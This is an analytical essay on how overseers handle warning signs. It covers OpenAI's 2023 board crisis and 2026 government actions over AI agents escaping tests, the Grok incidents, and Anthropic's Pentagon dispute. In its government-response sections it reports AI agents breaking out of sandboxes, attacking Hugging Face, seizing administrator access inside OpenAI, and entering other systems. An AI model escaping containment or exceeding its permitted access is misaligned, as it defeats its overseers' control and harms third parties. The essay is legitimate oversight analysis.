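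The investigators also knew how each case ended. In its *Preface* (2023), the Federal Reserve acknowledges that its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks and with the benefit of hindsight. The Federal Reserve's later *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* gives the haste and limited scope of that work as reasons for the second review. ESMA's reviewers tried to disregard what they had learned since the collapse and challenged one another about it. Such efforts are worthwhile, although people in Fischhoff's experiments could not disregard an outcome when told to. Hindsight affects the Madoff inquiry least, because its main criticism is that staff left out a routine check, which was a mistake whatever the check would have found.

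Overseers can also go wrong by believing a sign too readily. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because their governments believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, which made it look as if it had something to hide. The Iraq Survey Group, which the two governments and Australia sent to search the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. The alarm was false, though Saddam's government was dangerous in other ways. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had been "dead wrong" and had tended to explain away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. The governments could have tested the sign without a war by letting United Nations inspectors finish their work. The inspectors had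 returned in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles by the time of the invasion.

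## Case reports: AI developers' boards, and OpenAI's attempt to remove its chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and within five days agreed to take him back. The dismissal is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival, sued the company in 2024. Former directors and executives gave sworn evidence at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyers wanted the jury to distrust Altman and OpenAI's lawyers wanted it to trust him, so neither side was trying to give a balanced history.

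Few overseers have had more formal power than OpenAI's board. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and the subsidiary's investors had no vote on who ran it. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the structure was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on managers keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked for OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo.

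### What the directors knew

The signs had built up for more than a year. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, gave Altman a memo complaining that constant panic about projects and goals was causing "chaos and churn". Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Toner testified that the board learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her evidence on this point agrees with Toner's.

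Murati testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026). Futurism's *Under Oath* reports her most specific allegation, that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the internal board that reviewed new models for safety.

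Sutskever put many such complaints into a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. In his October 2025 deposition, which a user of the LessWrong forum posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he confirmed that the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought Altman should be removed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and did not show it to Altman, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

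Toner testified that the directors had "no one single cause" for the dismissal. They spoke of "a pattern of behavior" affecting Altman's honesty and his acceptance of board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial*). If her account is right, these directors considered the incidents together rather than judging each one separately.

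But they may have counted some of the same evidence more than once. Sutskever said most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked her account of the safety review with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. At the deposition, he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He had also repeated second-hand claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs. The memo named several people the directors might want to question, but he did not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. He said it "didn't occur to" him to talk to these people himself, and that he had since learned to treat second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

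Relying on one witness limits how much a long list of incidents can show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten incidents is twice as likely under a dangerous chief executive as under a harmless one. If the incidents were independent, they would raise the probability that the executive is dangerous from 2% to about 95%. Now suppose that all ten come from one witness, who would have a one in ten chance of making the same accusations against a harmless executive. The likelihood ratio of the whole list then cannot exceed 10, so the probability cannot exceed about 17%, however many incidents the witness adds. The directors did have some evidence of their own, such as the launch of ChatGPT, and Murati later repeated her main criticisms under oath. But in 2023, they might have learned more from a conversation with Kwon than from another 20 pages of screenshots.

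### A year of waiting for votes

Sutskever said in the deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it did not seem feasible. (Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026) reported from the trial that he had gathered evidence for about a year, a stronger claim than the deposition's.) He said he was waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three of the board's nine members left during 2023, which reduced the majority from five votes to four, the number of directors who signed the decision to dismiss Altman.

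Sutskever was waiting mainly for votes rather than for better evidence, which can justify a delay. Meanwhile, the company was becoming harder to restrain. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion early that year, and by November they were preparing to buy shares from its staff at a valuation of about $86 billion. Dismissing the chief executive therefore threatened employees' savings as well as their jobs.

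A dismissal in late 2022 might not have lasted, since Altman may have been just as popular then. Sutskever would probably have lost the vote in any case. But a director without a majority can still ask for a milder measure, such as an outside inquiry or a rule that managers must tell the board before each major release. Either would have been easier to defend than a dismissal and would have given the board better evidence for any later vote.

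### Why the board gave way

The four directors signed their decision on 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive. In public they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". That Sunday they added that his lack of transparency had kept them from supervising the company properly, but gave no example. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes trial exhibits that show how quickly the directors lost the company's support.

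Murati, whose complaints had helped start the process, did not defend the decision. She testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Toner complained that Murati wanted the directors to justify the dismissal but would not tell her team how much her evidence had contributed to it. Employees therefore heard a vague accusation from directors few of them knew, while Murati exchanged messages with Altman about his return. McCauley said the directors also heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been an "evil coup". That Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

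Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. Within days more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, had signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Murati was the first to sign. Nadella testified that he never got clarity about the lack of candour behind the dismissal. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but he also said that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible new directors, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). They vetoed at least two, and one later joined the board. Nadella described this as making suggestions.

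Sutskever also signed the letter, and said publicly on 20 November that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. In 2026 he explained that he had changed his position because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed, according to *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). He still stood by his criticism of Altman. He could hold both views with little inconsistency, because if the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft and done the same work there, removing him from OpenAI would have prevented very little harm.

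Suppose, for illustration, that L, the loss from a miss, was at first 20 times C, the loss from a false alarm. The threshold is then about 5%. If nine-tenths of the harm would move to Microsoft, L falls to 2C and the threshold rises to 33%. If OpenAI's collapse would also double the loss from a mistaken dismissal, the threshold rises to 50%, so a director could change sides without changing his mind about Altman.

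Some directors seem to have judged these costs differently. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, he said, replied in effect that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. The directors also talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. By Sutskever's account, he opposed the idea, the other directors were more favourable, and the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

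The directors acted in secret because Altman would probably have heard about it if they had questioned a dozen executives, and could have organised support before the vote. But without those interviews, they had no verified example they could publish to justify the dismissal and no senior manager ready to speak for them. They might have done better to put him on leave, announce an independent inquiry with a deadline, and explain the plan to Microsoft the same day. The staff might still have revolted, although a mass resignation is harder to organise over an inquiry than over a dismissal.

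### The case that the board was wrong

Altman rejects the directors' description of him and testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's case a "character assassination", according to The Standard. The lawyers also pointed out that the vast majority of employees had wanted Altman back. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the reinstatement, testified that Altman had been forthright about his financial conflicts of interest.

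The dismissal may have been a badly handled management dispute. Murati, who wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her, said her concerns were "completely management related". The dismissal can also be read as a struggle for control in which both sides made moves. Altman and the outside directors disagreed over who should sit on the board. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, which he thought was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. Sutskever discussed her possible removal with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

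WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to review the dismissal, reached a similar conclusion. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. The previous directors had believed that removing him would ease the management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised them for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

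This finding deserves weight because WilmerHale did the interviews that the directors had not done. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the two new directors who hired it. But Taylor and Summers got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and directors who have just backed a chief executive tend to keep defending that choice. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale dealt with Murati's allegation about the safety review.

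The finding also leaves open the main question of whether the board could supervise safety. A board depends on its chief executive for information, so if it can't trust him, it may be unable to supervise safety even when no product has been unsafe. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed that they could prove those facts.

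The allegations therefore differ in value as warning signs. Many harmless companies have chief executives who change priorities every week and play colleagues off against each other, so that behaviour is weak evidence of danger. Misleading a board about a safety check is probably much rarer in harmless companies, so that allegation has a higher likelihood ratio. It is also the one the directors could most easily have checked.

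Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, so they might gain if their evidence hurt it. But Sutskever also owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he stood to lose money if the company suffered.

### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning OpenAI into a profit-making business. He asked for about $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for both men to lose their positions. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The cut-off dates for the three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm to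 Musk had occurred before those dates.

All of those dates were more than a year before the dismissal, so the jury did not need to decide whether Altman had lied to his board or whether the directors were right to remove him. It also did not decide whether OpenAI had broken promises to its founders. The judge had also kept AI safety out of the case. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers, according to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*. The verdict left Altman in office and OpenAI's structure intact but did not clear him of the allegations or confirm them. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal.

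### Which step failed

In most of the misses outside AI, a warning got lost or nobody believed it. At OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever recorded the warning signs, the outside directors received and believed them, and the board removed the chief executive, the strongest action available to it. The removal failed because the staff and Microsoft could undo it. OpenAI's directors acted on too little proof to persuade anyone else, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors waited for more proof until the bank collapsed.

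The case is therefore poor evidence that boards give warnings too little weight. If WilmerHale's account is right, the four directors may even have given this warning too much. OpenAI's loss of control over its agents in 2026 does not prove the directors right either, since Anthropic had similar incidents under a different chief executive. The case is better evidence that timing matters, because a board may lose practical power to dismiss a chief executive as the company grows. Its legal authority stays the same, but a dismissal only works if staff, investors and customers accept it.

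The OpenAI board's failure to remove a popular chief executive may also have made later directors of AI developers more cautious, because they know that three of the four directors who tried, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, lost their seats. Sutskever blamed the board's inexperience, a rushed process and "legal advice that wasn't very good". Directors can fix all of these before a crisis by retaining their own lawyers and investigators, letting staff report to them without going through the chief executive, and agreeing which accusations would lead to an inquiry.

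### Who could remove a chief executive now

Developers' boards differ most in who chooses the directors.

| Developer | Who could remove the chief executive | What inside information reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, whose members the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can replace | Managers' reports; the head of the Foundation's safety committee can attend the company's board meetings |
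| Anthropic | The company's board, a majority of whose members an independent trust can elect | Managers' reports; the trustees get advance notice of some major decisions |
| Meta | The board in law, but Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all other shareholders and replace it | Managers' reports and the audits required of a listed company |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX, in law, but Musk has held most of SpaceX's votes | Mainly what Musk and his managers report |

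OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its conversion into a more conventional company. In a memorandum with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI accepted that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control and could appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The power to halt a release may matter more than the power to dismiss Altman, because a halt can be reversed and gives employees less reason to revolt.

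The memorandum did much less to separate the two boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, counts 11 directors at the Foundation, nine of whom, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to add a director who would serve only on its own board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. The other director outside the company's board is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

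The critics call this the bare minimum. Six votes make a majority of 11, so even if Christiano and Kolter agreed that Altman should be removed, they would need the votes of four directors who also oversee the commercial company. The overlap lets the Foundation's directors hear what the company's directors hear, but a manager who misleads one board also misleads most of the other. The critics also doubt that a handful of part-time directors can oversee safety without more staff of their own. Part of the problem in 2023 was that directors depended on two senior insiders for their evidence, and an observer's seat at board meetings does not fix that.

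Nothing in the memorandum prevents a repeat of the employees' revolt. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion at the time of the trial, roughly ten times the valuation at which investors were preparing to buy shares in November 2023. Its staff and backers therefore have more to lose from a sudden dismissal than they did then.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's crisis. The trust gives some of the shareholders' power to trustees who own no shares themselves and who choose their own successors. Through the trust, they hold a special class of share that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, with the number rising in stages to a majority of the board. They cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they could elect directors who would.

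The trust separates two jobs that OpenAI largely gives to the same people. Trustees have no investment to protect and do not help run the business, so they have less reason to excuse a profitable mistake, but they also see less of the company. They have a right to advance notice of certain decisions that could substantially change the business. That right does not cover a false answer to a safety team, which the trustees might hear about only if an employee told them. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Nobody has tested the trust in a dispute, and Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave as OpenAI's did.

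Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta, but his shares carry extra votes and give him about 60% of the total. Meta's directors could vote to dismiss him, and he could then replace them. Musk has similar control over xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He held more than three-quarters of SpaceX's votes, according to filings from before xAI joined. Years earlier, he had also sought a controlling stake in OpenAI. Sutskever testified that this push "just felt aggressive to me", and Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after the founders failed to agree on a new structure.

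Founder control has an advantage when the founder believes a warning, because he can delay a model at once and investors who would rather release it cannot remove him. But this protection depends on his judgement, and the directors can do little more than advise him. An employee who thinks the founder is ignoring a danger would have to go to a regulator, a court or the press, because nobody inside the company can overrule the founder.

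## Case reports: how governments responded to AI developers in 2025 and 2026

Governments have to restrain a company when nobody inside it can. In 2025 and 2026 they had to respond to AI agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI, and to a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that repeatedly produced offensive or illegal material. The US government also declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, for reasons unrelated to any accident.

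### OpenAI: what happened, and who knew

Most of what the public knows about the OpenAI incidents comes from the company or from people suing it. The two sides disagree more about who is to blame than about when events happened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | What authorities did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | Apparently no government | Nothing |
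| 9–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which then tells OpenAI | Nothing |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, and five days later OpenAI says its agents were responsible | Everyone | 3 August: 15 state attorneys general tell OpenAI to keep its records. 24 August: the EU AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. Early September: California opens a formal investigation |
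| 10 September | OpenAI tells Australia about the June incident | The Australian government, and the public from 23 September | California cites the incident when it sues in November |
| 20 September | Another agent escapes, during a training run | OpenAI within minutes, the public within a week | 30 September: California serves a subpoena, and an official confirms an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
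| By mid-November | OpenAI has counted more than 80 losses of control and made 27 public | California knows the total but few details | 16 November: California sues. December: Bloomberg reports that the European Commission plans formal proceedings |

The June incident was the earliest of these signs, but no overseer learned of it in time. OpenAI told the Australian government about it two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The company says it has not identified another incident as severe as that attack. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026) reports that California disagrees, citing the June incident.

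A prompt report might not have prevented the July attack. Australia does not regulate how a Californian company tests its models, and one agent in a statistics portal could have looked like a minor security lapse. California's new law did not require OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Governments never had the June sign, so they could not have given it too little weight. Legislators were partly responsible for this gap, because they had decided which incidents companies must report.

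### Quick questions, slow restraint

Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement that its agents were responsible for the intrusion, 15 states were demanding an explanation, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that they also told the company to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. Such a letter places little burden on a harmless company and makes it harder for a dangerous one to lose evidence, so it is justified even when danger is unlikely.

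Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. But none of the reported official steps before November required OpenAI to change how it tested its models.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes California's account of the escape on 20 September. According to the state, OpenAI had already strengthened its security, and it detected the agent's behaviour within minutes. The company recorded the warning but had no trigger to stop the run automatically, so the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

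OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), which cites the complaint. No authority had ordered the pause, and California served its subpoena only the day before the pause ended. OpenAI acted before any government restrained it, but nobody outside the company could check whether six days were enough.

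Bonta sued 118 days after OpenAI's announcement. That is fast compared with the SEC, which received complaints about Madoff for 16 years, but a company that doubles in size every four months would have doubled in that time. He could perhaps have sued earlier, as a nonprofit law group did on 29 September. The group alleged that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls that suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group evidently thought the public evidence was enough to start a case, but its filing doesn't show that the case could be won.

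The EU AI Office sent its first requests only three weeks after the Commission gained its new powers. How well it used them depends on whether the AI Act covers the July attack, which is still unsettled. If the Act does cover it, the Commission could have restricted OpenAI's models; otherwise, the office could do little more than ask. Officials who were unsure of their powers had good reason to start with questions, but also to settle the legal point before another agent escaped.

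The FTC may have been the first to act. Detrow and Myrow describe its investigation as following the attack on Hugging Face. But Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, the agency was responding to some earlier sign. Detrow and Myrow note that the investigation may still take years.

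Most of the other government lawsuits against OpenAI concern people who use ChatGPT. Florida sued on 1 June, before the summer's incidents (Fortune, 2026), and a group of states followed on 14 October (eight by most reports, nine by some). British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes Bonta's as the first state lawsuit specifically over the cyberattacks. Officials seem more willing to sue when they can point to an injured child than when an agent breaks into a database and few people notice, and drug regulators respond to visible victims in much the same way.

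### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on "information and belief", the usual legal phrase for facts that a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved. According to its introduction, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack, when agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources.

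Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and alleges that it deliberately removes some protections when it experiments with new models. The old warnings show that OpenAI knew such attacks were possible, not that it expected this test to go wrong. Alerts dated June or early July would be much stronger evidence, particularly if staff had discussed them. Without such records, a judge or jury would be prone to the same hindsight bias as the people in Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment.

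The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI missed the signs or saw them and carried on. Bonta went further in his newsletter a few days later, writing that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models closely but did not run the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy called for. To prove this, he needs the policy and the company's monitoring records from the same months, but he does not need to show how likely an attack was. An overseer with access to the records could have compared the two in the spring, before anything had gone wrong.

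OpenAI had made public only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control when Bonta sued, IBTimes UK reports. On 16 September it had published a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", Mint reports, so the missing incidents should appear even if they were minor, though OpenAI may still have been investigating them. According to the complaint, agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones. If so, the company's ability to monitor and stop its agents may have been at risk.

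Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and that the few dozen redacted messages it handed over described only selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give briefings without handing over its internal records.

A company trying to hide the problem would probably not have volunteered the number 80. But an overseer can do little with a total unless it also knows how serious each incident was, how long it lasted, and whether the same weakness kept returning. Bonta sued 47 days after the September subpoena, which is not long for a large company to produce its files. He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena first. But Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that a lawsuit could also lead to a fuller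 account of what happened and an order for better monitoring. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent that.

### Did California single OpenAI out?

A complaint by four nonprofit groups lends some support to OpenAI's objection that California has singled it out over an industry-wide problem. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed four days before California's, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and that another got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia. These are also allegations, and the nonprofits want the court to see a problem across the industry.

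Incident counts can't show which developer is more dangerous. Anthropic had three break-ins in its 140,000 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 80 break-ins would take about 3.7 million runs. OpenAI has not said how many runs its 80 incidents came from, and its total includes losses of control in which no agent entered anyone else's system. So its rate could be higher or lower than Anthropic's.

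Bonta told a conference in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap. The scale of the attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to have sued OpenAI first. Location explains the choice less well. Myrow suggests that California has an advantage as OpenAI's home state, but Anthropic, Google and Meta also have their headquarters there.

If every developer has the same problem, that is a reason to act against more companies rather than to leave OpenAI alone. But OpenAI can fairly complain if the state imposes costly changes on it but not on its rivals.

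### The chance to set conditions in 2025

California had the most leverage over OpenAI before any of this happened. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure and needed Attorney General Rob Bonta not to object. As in the thalidomide and Libra cases, the company had to satisfy officials before it could go ahead.

Bonta was already worried about how chatbots treated children. In August 2025, he and 44 other attorneys general warned 12 companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that they would answer for any harm, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that a month later he said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with Altman. On 28 October, he announced that he would not oppose the restructuring, after OpenAI agreed to prioritize safety and remain in California,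 according to MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025).

One possible sign of trouble that emerged that same month was OpenAI's use of subpoenas against Encode and The Midas Project, two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring. The company demanded their communications with lawmakers and former employees. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that Encode's lawyer called this intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the demands were a normal part of its lawsuit with Musk, whom the company suspected of supporting its critics. Joshua Achiam, who later testified to Altman's honesty, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". A company that puts legal pressure on its critics may also resist an overseer, but many harmless companies use aggressive lawyers, so the subpoenas were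 weak evidence of danger.

None of these signs concerned agents escaping from tests, so Bonta had no particular reason in 2025 to demand better test environments. A fairer question is whether he could check the promises he obtained. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns against the restructuring, says there is growing evidence that OpenAI withheld important facts while seeking his approval. If this is true, OpenAI misled him, and he needed a way to verify what it told him.

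The Boot and Thakor model predicts that an official who has approved a company will be slow to admit that it is dangerous. Bonta sued just over a year after approving OpenAI's plan, which counts against the prediction. By then, though, OpenAI had announced the attack, so his suit did not reveal the failure to the public. His record fits the idea that elected officials act readily after a public incident but seldom before one. A simpler explanation that fits just as well is that a state's lawyers usually need to show unlawful conduct before they can sue.

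### Grok: did repetition bring stronger action?

Authorities easily learned about the failures of Grok, xAI's chatbot, because it answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network.

| Date | What Grok did | Main official responses |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | None of note |
| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | A Turkish court blocked some posts, and a Polish minister asked the European Commission to investigate |
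| November 2025 | Posted, in French, a claim used by Holocaust deniers | Paris prosecutors added it to an existing investigation of X |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | Made sexualised images of real people, some apparently children, at users' request | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain, the EU and California opened investigations; French police searched X's offices |

xAI attributed the May incident to an unauthorised change in Grok's instructions, and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Two months later it blamed the praise of Hitler on a faulty update that had been live for about 16 hours, and apologised. An overseer could have asked at that point whether the promised reviews existed and why they had missed the update.

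Grok's sexualised images were a much larger problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had earlier sued, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million of them in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor X. In January the company limited image-making on X to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes.

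Official action became stronger, but repetition may have had little to do with it, because the content of the incidents had also changed. Sexual images of children are illegal in most countries, whereas a chatbot's political remarks often break no law. Governments would probably have responded almost as strongly if the images had been Grok's first failure. Separating the effects of repetition and content would require a comparison with a company that had a clean record and whose product made similar images on a similar scale, and there was no obvious one.

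Only France clearly considered successive failures together. Prosecutors had opened an investigation into X's algorithms in 2025. They added the Holocaust-denial posts in November and the sexual images in January, and police searched the company's Paris offices on 3 February. Elsewhere, each failure tended to go to whichever authority dealt with that kind of content. All four failures may have happened because xAI changed its product without testing it well enough. If so, they are weaker evidence than four independent warning signs would be, but an inspection after the second failure might have found the cause before the images appeared.

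In January 2026, British authorities lacked powers they could have had. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But the law did not cover every use of a chatbot, and Ofcom said it could not investigate xAI over images made with the separate Grok service. In June 2025, Parliament had passed a law making it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. The government can be faulted for that delay of more than seven months, though Ofcom cannot be faulted for the powers it lacked.

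On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened formal proceedings. EU law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of an important new feature before they introduce it. The Commission can therefore ask whether X made a proper assessment, without proving that anyone foresaw these particular images. The Commission could already use this law in July 2025, when the Polish minister complained.

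Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. They blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January and restored access within about three weeks, after X had promised safeguards. The blocks were an effective use of a reversible measure, though nobody can tell how much they influenced X, because several larger governments were also threatening action that week.

California followed on 14 January, when Bonta opened an investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) mentions it alongside the OpenAI case. Bonta had warned xAI about children's safety less than five months earlier. The US Defense Department seemed unconcerned by xAI's record. It gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, within a week of the posts about Hitler, though it gave similar contracts to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On 12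 January 2026, during the dispute over the images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would soon run on the military's networks.

### Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk"

Less than seven weeks later, the same department treated Anthropic as a danger. The department wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop them. When it refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

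Congress had created that label mainly to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. The government argued that a company with its own limits on military use might alter its model or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model once the military was running it, and that it was only declining contract terms. It also argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. The department's own behaviour was hard to reconcile with an urgent risk of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to use an emergency law to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, and agencies had six months to stop using it.

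The government's concern had some basis, because an army that depends on a supplier with its own rules may find that supplier unavailable in a crisis. But Anthropic's refusal was poor evidence of intended sabotage, because a saboteur would more likely accept the contract and say nothing than state its limits beforehand, as an honest supplier would. The department could also address its concern at much lower cost by buying from someone else. Once it had done that, the designation could prevent only whatever harm remained from other companies' use of Claude, yet it imposed large extra costs on Anthropic and its customers.

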